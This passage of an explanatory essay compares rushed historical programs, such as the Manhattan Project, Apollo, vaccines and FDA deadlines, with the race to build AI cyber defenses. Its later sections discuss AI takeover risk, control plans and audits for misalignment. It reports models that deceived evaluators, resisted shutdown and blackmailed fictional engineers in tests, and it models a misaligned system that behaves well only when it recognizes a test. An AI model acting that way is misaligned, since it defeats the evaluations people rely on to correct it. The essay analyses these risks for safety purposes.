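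Other figures measure effort instead of results. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month, but that figure doesn't show how many flaws NATO fixed. The $1 billion commitment includes access to products whose prices OpenAI sets. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had a financial interest in showing that their models were powerful and that customers needed them. Their warnings could still be correct, but this interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

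Finding flaws faster may not help much if organizations are slow to install the fixes. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in six months, and defenders need two months to find a flaw and write a fix. If 20 percent of the remaining users install the fix in each of the next four months, 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, are still exposed when attackers get their model. If a better model lets defenders find the flaw and write the fix in one month, the figure falls only to 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. If defenders still need two months but 40 percent of the remaining users install the fix each month, it falls to 0.6⁴, or 13 percent. Even OpenAI found a gap between fixes its engineers had accepted and fixes running on its machines. Bomey and Sabin report that some security teams are already overwhelmed.

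OpenAI has tried to deal with this in open-source software, where a few volunteers may maintain a program that millions of people use. In its Patch the Planet project, run with the security company Trail of Bits, experts check each flaw and test a repair before the volunteers decide whether to accept it. This is slower than sending the volunteers everything a model finds, but it should produce more usable repairs.

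The Hugging Face break-in also tested whether a defender could get help in an emergency. When the company tried to investigate with American models, the models' safeguards interfered. Anthropic had designed Mythos to limit its answers to some cybersecurity requests, and Hugging Face could not use it for the investigation. It used a Chinese model instead. This one case does not show that the safeguards were wrong, since a request to analyze an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. But a developer that restricts its best model needs to approve hospitals, utilities and software companies before they are attacked, because they will have little time to apply afterward.

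## Which safeguards survived acceleration and which were cut

The table puts the four questions about speed, safeguards, stop authority and accidents to all eight cases. It gives only the main examples.

| Case | How managers gained time | Safeguards kept | Safeguards cut or missing | Who could stop the work | Accidents and other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Parallel methods; construction before the science was settled | Safety engineers; spare reactor tubes; remote reactor sites | Warnings about fallout; protection against slow radiation harm | The Army; safety staff only advised | 62 work deaths by the official count, others at Los Alamos; fallout |
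| Soviet and British plutonium | Plants started without enough waste storage; longer gaps between anneals | Medical checks at Mayak; chimney filters at Windscale | Dose limits and warnings at Mayak; thermometers at Windscale | The organizations that made the plutonium | Radiation sickness; Techa pollution; Kyshtym explosion; Windscale fire |
| First ballistic missiles | Concurrency | Separate control centers for silo crews | Ground tests before flight; a cleared launch pad | Military commanders | 92 dead in the R-16 explosion; 53 at Searcy; four silos lost |
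| Apollo and Soyuz | Fewer test flights | Ground firing of rocket stages | Fire precautions; a successful Soyuz flight without a crew | Program managers; a Soviet state commission | Three astronauts and one cosmonaut dead |
| Emergency vaccines | Production at risk; fast licensing | Large trials; monitoring boards in 2020 | Repeat tests of each lot in 1955; a stopping rule in 1976 | Health officials; the FDA | Polio from the Cutter vaccine; Guillain-Barré syndrome; rare clots |
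| Missile defense | Deployment before testing | Reports by an independent test office | Intercept tests before deployment; cost baselines | The Pentagon; testers only reported | Failed tests; interceptors with a shared fault |
| Biodefense laboratories | Construction without a national plan | Registration; staff screening | Enough inspectors; proof that germs were dead | CDC, except over itself | One known infection; shipments of live anthrax |
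| AI cyber defense | Early access for defenders; internal tests during development | Vetting of users; human review of important repairs | Monitoring during a hacking test | The developers | The Hugging Face break-in |

Eight well-known cases can't prove a general rule, but they can expose explanations that are too simple.

### Safeguards that save time

The Manhattan District defended its safety engineers by pointing out that injured workers could not build bombs. If managers generally think this way, a safeguard should survive a rush when cutting it would delay the program. DuPont's spare reactor tubes and NASA's ground firings of each Saturn V stage fit this explanation. Both took some time but guarded against a much longer delay.

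The R-16 explosion does not fit this pattern. Leaving the pad and draining the rocket would have protected the program as well as the people, but the managers refused because they weighed a delay that was certain against an accident that might not happen. Suppose a safeguard delays a program by 30 days and the accident it prevents would delay it by a year. A manager who cares only about the schedule should skip the safeguard whenever the chance of an accident is below 30 ÷ 365, or about 8 percent. That is a terrible risk to take with people's lives, and the calculation assumes that the manager estimates the odds correctly. Nedelin and his colleagues probably thought the risk was far lower than it was.

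Other safeguards survived or disappeared for reasons unrelated to the schedule. Windscale's builders installed Cockcroft's filters in the chimneys even though the filters complicated construction and did not help produce plutonium. Soviet officials withheld warnings from the villagers along the Techa to keep the plant secret.

### Someone outside the schedule

Outsiders' power to halt the work explains fairly well why safeguards survived in the COVID-19 vaccine programs. The FDA kept its two-month follow-up rule despite pressure from the White House, and monitoring boards could see trial data that the companies could not. At Mayak and Tyuratam, the people in charge of safety answered to the people in charge of output, with terrible results.

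But outsiders with formal power often failed to use it. In 1955 the government's vaccine laboratory could have held back any lot of polio vaccine, but it relied mostly on the manufacturers' own records. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways. A series of fatal crashes followed. An inspector who depends on the manufacturer for information may approve mistakes the manufacturer missed.

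Some people without formal power did better. Cockcroft could not order Hinton to build filters, and DuPont was only a contractor, but program leaders found their expertise and standing hard to ignore. Authority to stop work therefore seems to work best when its holder has independent information and can risk making enemies.

The FDA may not deserve all the credit for the safeguards that survived in the COVID-19 vaccine programs. The companies also needed the public's trust, while the builders of bombs and missiles didn't need anyone's consent. We can't tell from these cases how much of the difference came from the FDA and how much from the need for public trust.

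### Harm that comes later

Managers might also cut protection against delayed harm first, because any illness would appear long after their deadline. The Manhattan Project, for example, had full-time safety engineers to prevent falls and electric shocks, but routine checks for radioactive material inside workers' bodies began only after the project ended. Hanford's releases of radioactive iodine and the waste in the Techa River are other examples. In 2020 the vaccine companies kept their large trials but shortened the safety follow-up.

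The evidence suggests that when a program threatened people with both immediate and delayed harm, it usually protected them better from the immediate kind. There is less support for the broader claim that programs kept their safeguards against immediate harm. Managers in the missile and space programs cut protection against fires and explosions that killed people within minutes. Mayak also fits the broader claim poorly, since its managers tolerated doses that made young workers sick within a few years. Even so, Mayak's workers got more protection than the villagers downstream.

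The same difference in timing affects regulators. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and Congress can quickly punish it by cutting its budget, while the harm from a hasty decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. The paper tests this idea on several hundred drugs.

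### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to pay for more staff. In return, the agency had to review 90 percent of new drugs on time or risk losing the money. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for others.

Approvals bunched before these deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues found that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Two months after the deadline, the rate had fallen by a factor of nearly twelve. There was no such peak before 1992.

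They then compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for the disease, the year, the company's experience and how new the treatment was. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

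KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives figures from Carpenter's earlier work. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 would have had such a problem instead of about 13. Carpenter had revised these figures after the FDA found missing warnings in his data, and he found errors in the FDA's records too.

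The main difficulty is that risky drugs may take longer to review. If reviewers approve the easy cases early and argue over the hard ones until time runs out, drugs approved at the deadline will have more problems even if nobody rushes. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that staff hurry through the final stage, when they settle the label and the plans for managing known risks. Their evidence for this, from advisory committee meetings, is only suggestive.

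*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) tests whether internal deadlines affect drug safety. Regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, although no rule requires it. In the United States, December accounts for 15 percent of approvals, about twice the average for other months. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of side effects than those approved in other months, in both the United States and the European Union.

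Companies might have timed weak applications to arrive when regulators were busy. Submission dates indicate when each American drug was due for a decision, and drugs due in December were no more dangerous than others. Drugs actually approved in December were also no more novel. These findings make haste a more likely cause but don't prove it, because regulators still chose which drugs to finish before the holidays.

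Cohen and colleagues also estimated the number of deaths. In the United States and European Union, regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug has about 1,200 reports of side effects. A 20 percent increase would add roughly 18,500 reports. If 7.6 percent of them involve a death, as in the American data, that is about 1,400 deaths a year. The estimate is uncertain because a report does not establish that the drug killed the patient. It also ignores patients whom the drugs helped sooner.

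Several studies, some by FDA staff, dispute the danger of deadlines or complicate it:

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begosh and colleagues | Drugs from before and after the 1992 law | No significant difference in black-box warnings |
| Schick and colleagues | 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and sold before 2010 | No link between review timing and later warnings or withdrawals |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 | 1.9 times as many safety events after approval near a deadline, but fewer than half as many after reviews under 200 days |

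*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, examined whether the 1992 law had made drugs more dangerous overall. Its result is compatible with Carpenter's, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, who may have prevented mistakes earlier in the process.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, contradict Carpenter more directly. According to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, they checked how close each approval came to its goal date and found that this predicted neither boxed warnings nor safety withdrawals. But their sample had only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also worked for the FDA, whose approvals they were studying.

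In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) studied a partly different set of drugs and again found more safety problems among those approved close to the regulatory deadline. Drugs with short reviews had fewer problems, which suggests that speed alone is not the cause, although the drugs that are easiest to evaluate probably get the shortest reviews. The median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, which helps explain why a reviewer with a deadline next week might not worry enough about such events.

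On balance, approvals near a deadline probably do carry some extra risk, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Spacecraft, overtime and profit targets

In the 1990s NASA tried to build science spacecraft "faster, better, cheaper". After NASA lost two Mars missions in 1999, David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation asked when a mission was developed too fast or too cheaply for its goals. He ranked more than 40 spacecraft from 0 to 1 on 21 measures, such as weight, power and data rate, and averaged the rankings into a complexity index.

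Bitten (2008), in *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends*, presents a later version with more missions. If *c* is the complexity index, typical development time in months is about

20.1 × *e*^(1.72*c*).

A spacecraft with an index of 0.4 would typically take 40 months, and one with an index of 0.8 would take 80. Building the more complex one in 40 months would put it well below the curve, in what Bitten calls a "no-fly zone", where failures were more common.

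Bearden's original evidence for this was fragile. Smart, Fryer and Born (2001) tried to reproduce it in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, using slightly different data and 14 measures instead of 21, because some of Bearden's overlapped. They found that complexity explained only 7 percent of the variation in development time, against 46 percent in his analysis. Only half of the failed missions had less money or time than average for their complexity, about what chance would produce. Fryer and Born worked at NASA's Goddard center, which had done well with small, cheap missions, so they had some stake in the answer. In the later data, complexity explains 72 percent of the variation in development time, but that does not by itself show that short schedules cause failures.

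Planetary missions offer a better comparison because the positions of the planets determine their deadlines. A team that misses a launch window to Mars must wait about 26 months for the next one. In Bitten's figures, ten planetary missions overran their schedules by an average of only 4 percent, compared with 38 percent for 56 missions in Earth orbit. Only 30 percent of the planetary missions fully succeeded, compared with 84 percent of the others. Fixed deadlines may have forced some of them to launch before they were ready. But planetary missions were also more complex, and landing on Mars is hard even with plenty of time, so the gap in success rates exaggerates the effect of the deadline.

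NASA's two Mars rovers, launched in 2003, show that money can sometimes make up for a lack of time. Their 33-month schedule looked too short. NASA added double and triple shifts and extra test equipment, and the cost rose from $299 million to $420 million. Both rovers worked far longer than planned. Bearden said the project was "very fast, but we think NASA funded it adequately", according to The Space Review.

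Extra shifts have their own dangers. Allard Dembe and colleagues (2005) used job histories from 10,793 Americans and found a 61 percent higher injury rate in jobs with overtime than in jobs without it. They adjusted for occupation and industry, but within an occupation the more dangerous jobs may also require more overtime.

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found that injuries at American companies were roughly 5 to 15 percent more common when a company just met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts than when it missed or beat them comfortably, probably because managers close to the target increased workloads and cut spending, including on safety. A company that narrowly hits its target should otherwise resemble one that narrowly misses, so this is fairly good evidence that pressure causes injuries. The study is observational, though, and concerns ordinary business targets rather than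 emergencies.

In a survey of copper miners, Tahira Probst and Maja Graso (2013) found that those who felt more pressure to produce had more accidents and reported fewer of them. If hurried programs have the same problem, their official injury rates will be lower than the true rates.

### Whether reform needed an accident

Most of the lasting reforms followed an accident. Los Alamos moved its criticality experiments to remote control after Slotin's death, NASA strengthened its safety offices after the Apollo 1 fire, and the government rewrote the polio vaccine rules after the Cutter cases.

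Kroll and colleagues argue that in many famous disasters people knew the risk beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting on it. Roth and Hendel had warned about oxygen fires, and Eddy reportedly saw Cutter's vaccine paralyze monkeys. The accidents mainly gave other people a reason to listen.

DuPont's engineers and Cockcroft, however, acted before anything had gone wrong, and the Air Force began its system safety work before the silo explosions. The FDA's two-month rule in 2020 also came before any accident with a COVID-19 vaccine, although injuries from earlier vaccines had influenced it. The record probably understates the role of foresight, because prevented accidents don't lead to inquiries.

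SUBSAFE, one of the most durable reforms, was also a response to deaths. The Navy created it in 1963, after the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive that April, killing all 129 people aboard. A burst pipe had probably flooded the engine room. Before the dive, the shipyard had tested 145 pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent of them below standard, but the submarine went to sea without ultrasound tests of the other joints.

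The SUBSAFE program covers only the parts that keep water out and those that bring a flooded submarine back to the surface. The shipyard must have physical evidence, such as a test result or measurement, that each part meets the standard. An engineer's assurance is not enough, and the program manager cannot relax a requirement alone. The narrow scope probably helps SUBSAFE survive, since managers would find such strict rules harder to defend if they also covered areas like the galley.

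Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank near the Azores in May 1968 with 99 men. At the old rate it would have lost about 20 more. The improvement is large, but SUBSAFE can't account for all of it, because the earlier figure includes losses of primitive boats and losses in wartime training.

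The loss of the *Scorpion* is a disputed exception, which the Navy does not count against SUBSAFE because the submarine had never been certified. The Navy had shortened its 1967 overhaul to return it to service sooner, and postponed much of the SUBSAFE work, including a working emergency system for emptying the ballast tanks. A court of inquiry could not establish why it sank. Some investigators blamed one of its own torpedoes, others a battery explosion or flooding. The postponed work might have saved the crew if the cause was flooding, but might have made no difference if it was a torpedo. Whatever the cause, the Navy had let an uncertified submarine keep operating because it wanted more submarines at sea, so even this program had a large gap in its early years.

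### What secrecy did to learning

The Navy kept much of its inquiry into the loss of the *Thresher* secret, but it taught the lessons to the people who needed them, so SUBSAFE staff could study the accident. Secrecy does the most damage when it keeps information from people doing similar work. The Soviet government hid the R-16 and Kyshtym disasters for about three decades, so foreign engineers handling similar fuels or waste could learn little from them. Britain withheld the full Windscale report for about as long.

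By contrast, NASA's review board published thousands of pages on the Apollo 1 fire, which any engineer working with oxygen could read, and NASA still won the race to the Moon. Some information does need protection, such as how to build a warhead, but officials often also classified facts that are rarely useful to an enemy, such as that a tank has lost its cooling.

Secrecy can also keep people from finding out whether they need to hurry at all.

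### Whether the emergency was real

One historical argument is that the United States twice raced against an opponent that was not racing. In June 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale bomb program. They thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they lacked materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, also could not rule out that a chain reaction would ignite the atmosphere. The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project two months later.

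The supposed missile gap was a similar mistake. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research organization close to the Air Force, later recalled a 1961 estimate that the Soviets had four. The United States had about 40. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence had also predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. The Soviets had about 30 of the main type in 1956 and never built more than 93, while the American fleet grew to over 2,500.

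If these races were based on mistakes, their main effect was to produce dangerous weapons sooner, perhaps by a decade for the bomb and five years for large missile forces. The scientists and analysts share responsibility because neither effort could have succeeded without them, and Ellsberg came to deeply regret his part.

This argument is stronger for the size of the missile force than for the decision to build missiles. The Atlas missile became a top priority in 1954, three years before the alarm over the missile gap, and the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile first, in August 1957. American officials were right that the Soviets could build such missiles but overestimated how many they had built. Officials also sometimes underestimated the Soviets. Many expected them to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took them four years. The claim that the bomb would otherwise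 have come ten years later is also speculative, since British scientists had concluded in 1941 that one was feasible and the Soviets had started their own small program during the war.

The decision to start the Manhattan Project is even easier to defend. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and nobody in Washington or London could know what Hitler would decide. Even a 10 percent chance that Germany would get the bomb first was a good reason to start, so the decision was right on the available evidence, even though it rested on a false belief.

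That defense weakens as better evidence arrives. By late 1944, American investigators following the armies into Europe had found papers showing Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat heard from a colleague that there was no German program to deter, and left Los Alamos. He is the only scientist known to have quit for that reason. According to Ellsberg, officials kept Rotblat from telling others why he was leaving by threatening to deport him. Many who stayed had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan and curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

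The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory had never worked harder than in the months that followed. Missile production also continued after the 1961 estimate, which was so secret that few people could use it to argue for restraint. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The threat had also become more real by then, because the Soviets were building up their own force, perhaps partly in response to the American buildup.

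Some programs slowed down or ended. After the first Moon landings, NASA canceled the last three planned missions as its budget shrank. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969 without waiting for the Soviets to do the same. Soviet leaders signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. But they assumed the Americans would cheat, and they secretly expanded their own program into the largest in history. By then many laboratories and careers depended on the program, which gave the laboratories' leaders good reason to believe in the threat.

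## Racing to build defenses against dangerous AI

Like the scientists who feared a German bomb, AI developers have to guess what their rivals are doing. They also have to worry that their own defensive system will be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, explored this problem with an imaginary company called Magma. Magma expects to have transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within a year. Another developer is likely to release something similar between six months and two years later. Magma's system could help protect people from other developers' systems, but it might be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

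Magma therefore has to weigh the risk from its own system (action risk) against the risk from a less careful developer (inaction risk). Karnofsky has compared the developers to people racing through a minefield where one mine could endanger them all.

### When to stop testing

Magma should release its system when another month of testing would add more risk than it removed. As an invented example, suppose the system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if Magma releases it today, and each month of testing and repair removes a quarter of the remaining risk. Because a rival is catching up, waiting adds half a percentage point of risk in the first month, one point in the second, one and a half in the third, and so on. Suppose also that releasing Magma's system ends the danger from the rival.

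| Months of testing | Action risk (%) | Inaction risk so far (%) | Approximate total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 1.5 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 10.5 | 14.1 |

Magma should release after four months, because the fourth month removes 2.1 percentage points of action risk and adds 2.0 points of inaction risk, while the fifth would remove 1.6 and add 2.5. Even at this best release date, the total risk is about 11 percent, which nobody would accept for an airliner or a vaccine.

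If the rival were six months further behind, Magma could test for seven months, and the total risk would fall to about 3 percent. Protecting the model from theft is very valuable for this reason, since a thief could erase the lead overnight. If each month of testing removed only a tenth of the remaining risk, Magma should release after three months, at a total risk of nearly 18 percent, because further testing would remove too little risk to justify the delay. If the system could prevent only half the harm from the rival, waiting would add half as much risk, and Magma should test for five months.

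No real developer knows these numbers. Managers who consider themselves careful will tend to underestimate their own risk and overestimate everyone else's, and both errors favor an early release. If several companies think this way, each will regard the others as careless.

### When the rival reacts

Magma's rival advances at a fixed pace in this example, but a real one might speed up in response. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this problem in a 2016 model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents how fast it could build the AI without precautions. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which determines how likely its system is to avoid a disaster. Precautions slow the team down, so

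score = *c* − *s*.

The team with the highest score finishes first, and a disaster would hurt everyone equally.

Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.9 and the other has 0.6. Both teams consider losing as bad as a disaster, so the trailing team takes no precautions, and its score (capability minus safety level) is 0.6. The leader can still win with a safety level just under 0.3, which leaves about a 70 percent chance of disaster. If its lead were 0.6 instead of 0.3, it could cut that chance to about 40 percent. If both teams had to use a safety level of 1, the same team would win, with a score of −0.1 against −0.4, and there would be no disaster.

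The model therefore supports rules that apply to every developer, since equal precautions need not change who wins. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This complicates the case for companies being more open, although publishing safety methods is different from publishing how far ahead a company is.

Economists usually expect people to wait longer before an irreversible decision if a mistake would do more harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players rush ahead however large the catastrophe might be. This can happen if a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, because a company then faces the same catastrophe whether or not it waits. Its decision affects only who gets the prize if nothing goes wrong.

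These results depend on what the players want and expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build AGI (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) is not even in a country's own interest. Racing sacrifices some safety for speed, and the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters think. Racing also makes rivals more likely to race, so a government that assumes its rival will never slow down may help make that true.

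### The case for going faster

Delay can also kill people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a year's delay would mean many more deaths. Delaying cyber defenses would do harm sooner, because attackers can already exploit a hospital's unpatched computers. Health officials faced a similar choice between the risks of delay and the risks of going ahead when they suspended the polio vaccine in 1955.

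A careful developer may also make things worse by stopping alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrated this with rough numbers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if the careful company moves quickly, but only 60 percent if a competitor does so instead. The careful company would then lower that chance by 20 percentage points by stopping.

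The calculation changes if stopping might persuade the others to stop as well. Suppose things would then go well 95 percent of the time, and call the chance of persuading them *x*. Stopping is the better choice if

0.95*x* + 0.60(1 − *x*) > 0.80,

which means *x* has to be above about 57 percent. That is a lot to expect from competitors, but the chance isn't zero. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued against slowing down two days earlier.

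The case for speed is strongest for tools whose mistakes people can undo. If an AI system writes a bad software patch, an engineer can remove it. The case is much weaker for a system that acts on its own across many networks, because the people who released it might not be able to withdraw it.

### How much time developers might have

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts possible responses by how much political support they need and how much time they would provide for safety work. The time each plan provides suggests which of the older safeguards would fit into it.

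| Plan | Who acts | Lead time | Safeguards that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | 10 years | Long tests between stages; inspectors in every country; a full stop after an accident |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Outside tests before each stage; competing safety methods; a pause of several months |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Several audits at once; limited internal use; a pause of a few weeks |
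| D | A small team inside a company with little support | Not specified | Monitoring; cheap tests; conditions for raising an alarm |

There is also a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, but it is plausible that the risk is higher under Plan E.

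Older safeguards would take longer than some of these lead times. NASA's 20-month pause after the Apollo 1 fire would fit into Plan A and perhaps Plan B. The essay on Apollo and AI proposes 60 business days of outside testing (about 12 weeks), which is longer than the shortest lead in Plan C. A company with so little time might hand much of its safety research to AI systems before it fully understands them. Greenblatt expects such a handoff to be "janky", or makeshift, but still thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, because they need less political support.

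The industry seems to be closest to Plan C. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if the US government made every American company slow down, their lead over China would often be too short for Plan B. Getting more time would mean slowing Chinese developers as well, by agreement or by restricting what they can buy.

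### Old safeguards in a new industry

The Manhattan Project pursued two bomb materials in case one failed. AI developers can do something similar by checking a model in several unrelated ways. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a plan to audit a model repeatedly during training, using methods such as studying its inner workings and testing it with unusual prompts. If the auditors found signs of misalignment, the team would look for the cause, return to an earlier version and train it differently.

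However, repeated attempts can make a model that passes its audits seem safer than it is. Suppose 95 percent of attempts produce a misaligned model, and the audits catch 90 percent of those. Of every 1,000 attempts, 95 misaligned models and all 50 good ones pass, so about two-thirds of the models that pass are misaligned. Anthropic's plan partly allows for this by having researchers change course if they keep failing in the same way. Parallel audits also add less protection if they miss the same problems, just as extra interceptors do if they share a faulty part.

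Staged testing is harder for AI than it was for vaccines. Drug companies could keep doses in a freezer until the trial ended, but a thief can copy a stored AI model, and employees may already be using it for research. Even a model that nobody plans to release can do damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Testing therefore has to begin inside the company, first on an isolated network and then in limited internal use, before a few outside users get access. Managers could set the conditions for each step in advance, as NASA did when it required Apollo 7 to succeed before Apollo 8 went to the Moon.

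DuPont's spare reactor tubes allowed for problems that nobody had identified. An AI developer could leave a similar margin by using a weaker system than its best one that was still good enough for the job. Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* suggests training some systems not to plan many steps ahead, and training others on people's approval of their plans, and rarely or never on the results. These systems would be less useful but less dangerous. Margins like this are easy to give up under pressure because nothing breaks right away, as when a NASA official lowered the safety factor for the shuttle's booster rings.

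Several people have proposed giving outsiders more power to stop AI work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls for laws on testing and auditing, and for independent evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could also block a release or internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) supports this but expects many disputed decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is immature. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

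The US government may already have used such a power. Parekh reports that it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. If so, an outside body can stop an AI product, but a single order is a poor substitute for inspectors with regular access and clear rules.

OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face incident is the nearest equivalent to NASA's pause after the fire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He added that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Verification is important because competitors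 have little reason to join a pause that outsiders cannot check.

### Where the comparison breaks down

When Fermi tested his reactor in Chicago, he could measure the chain reaction and compare it with a known limit. AI researchers have no similar number for how close a model is to escaping control. They can test whether it writes working attack software, but they have no settled theory to predict what goals it will pursue in a new situation. Lifland thinks another year or two of work will not be enough to know with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than people. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely if they take enough care. This difference accounts for much of their disagreement about how long to wait.

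An AI model may also act against the people testing it. Unlike a cracked valve, a model might behave well because it has recognized a test. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), an opinion piece for The Hill, mentions controlled tests in which models tried to deceive evaluators, resist shutdown and blackmail fictional engineers.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and a test catches 90 percent of misaligned models. If the model passes, that chance falls to about 1 percent. Now suppose a misaligned model recognizes the test 80 percent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 18 percent of misaligned models, and passing it lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8 percent. Repeating the test would not help if the model recognized it every time. Missile fault trees have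 a similar weakness because they assume random failures.

AI researchers have some advantages over missile engineers. They can copy a model and run it through the same situation thousands of times without destroying anything. They can also read its written reasoning and study its internal calculations, although neither is a reliable guide to everything it might do.

A catastrophe might also be impossible to reverse. Officials could stop giving people the swine flu vaccine, and NASA could redesign the Apollo spacecraft, but if an AI system took control of important infrastructure and kept people from shutting it down, they might never get the chance to fix the mistake. Less extreme failures can also be permanent, because a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall every copy. People can still learn from accidents if small ones come first and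 resemble the large one. The Hugging Face break-in was useful in this way, but an AI system capable of seizing power might fail in ways that today's systems do not.

The biggest practical difference may be that AI systems can do some of the safety research, which could make a short lead more useful. If AI systems did ten months of human research in one month, a three-month lead would allow for 30 months of work. But people would still have only three months to check it, and a misaligned system might leave out results that revealed its own faults. The same systems can also speed up work on more dangerous models. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the AI labor goes to safety and how well people can verify the results. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI in safety research "nebulous".

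### Familiar faults

Critics say the AI industry already shows normalization of deviance. Developers know that models sometimes cheat on tests or get around restrictions, but they release new models anyway, and these faults seem tolerable because no catastrophe has happened. OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests in July fits this description fairly well.

A series of harmless releases is weak evidence of safety, as were the shuttle's successful flights before *Challenger*. It may be even weaker evidence for AI, because each shuttle flight used much the same design, while a new model can do things its predecessor could not. However, AI companies publish many of their models' faults and pay people to study them. NASA's engineers also studied the shuttle's damaged seals, but they came to believe they understood the problem, whereas many AI researchers openly say they do not understand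 theirs. It would be easier to judge whether companies are growing used to dangerous faults if they had to state beforehand which faults would delay a release.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

Wartime radar research may be a better comparison for AI defense than the Manhattan Project, which some supporters of a national AI program cite. Radar was useful only if many crews had working sets and engineers kept improving them, whereas a few bombs were enough to change the war. In the same way, a brilliant AI system for repairing software would achieve little if hospitals and water companies did not install the repairs.

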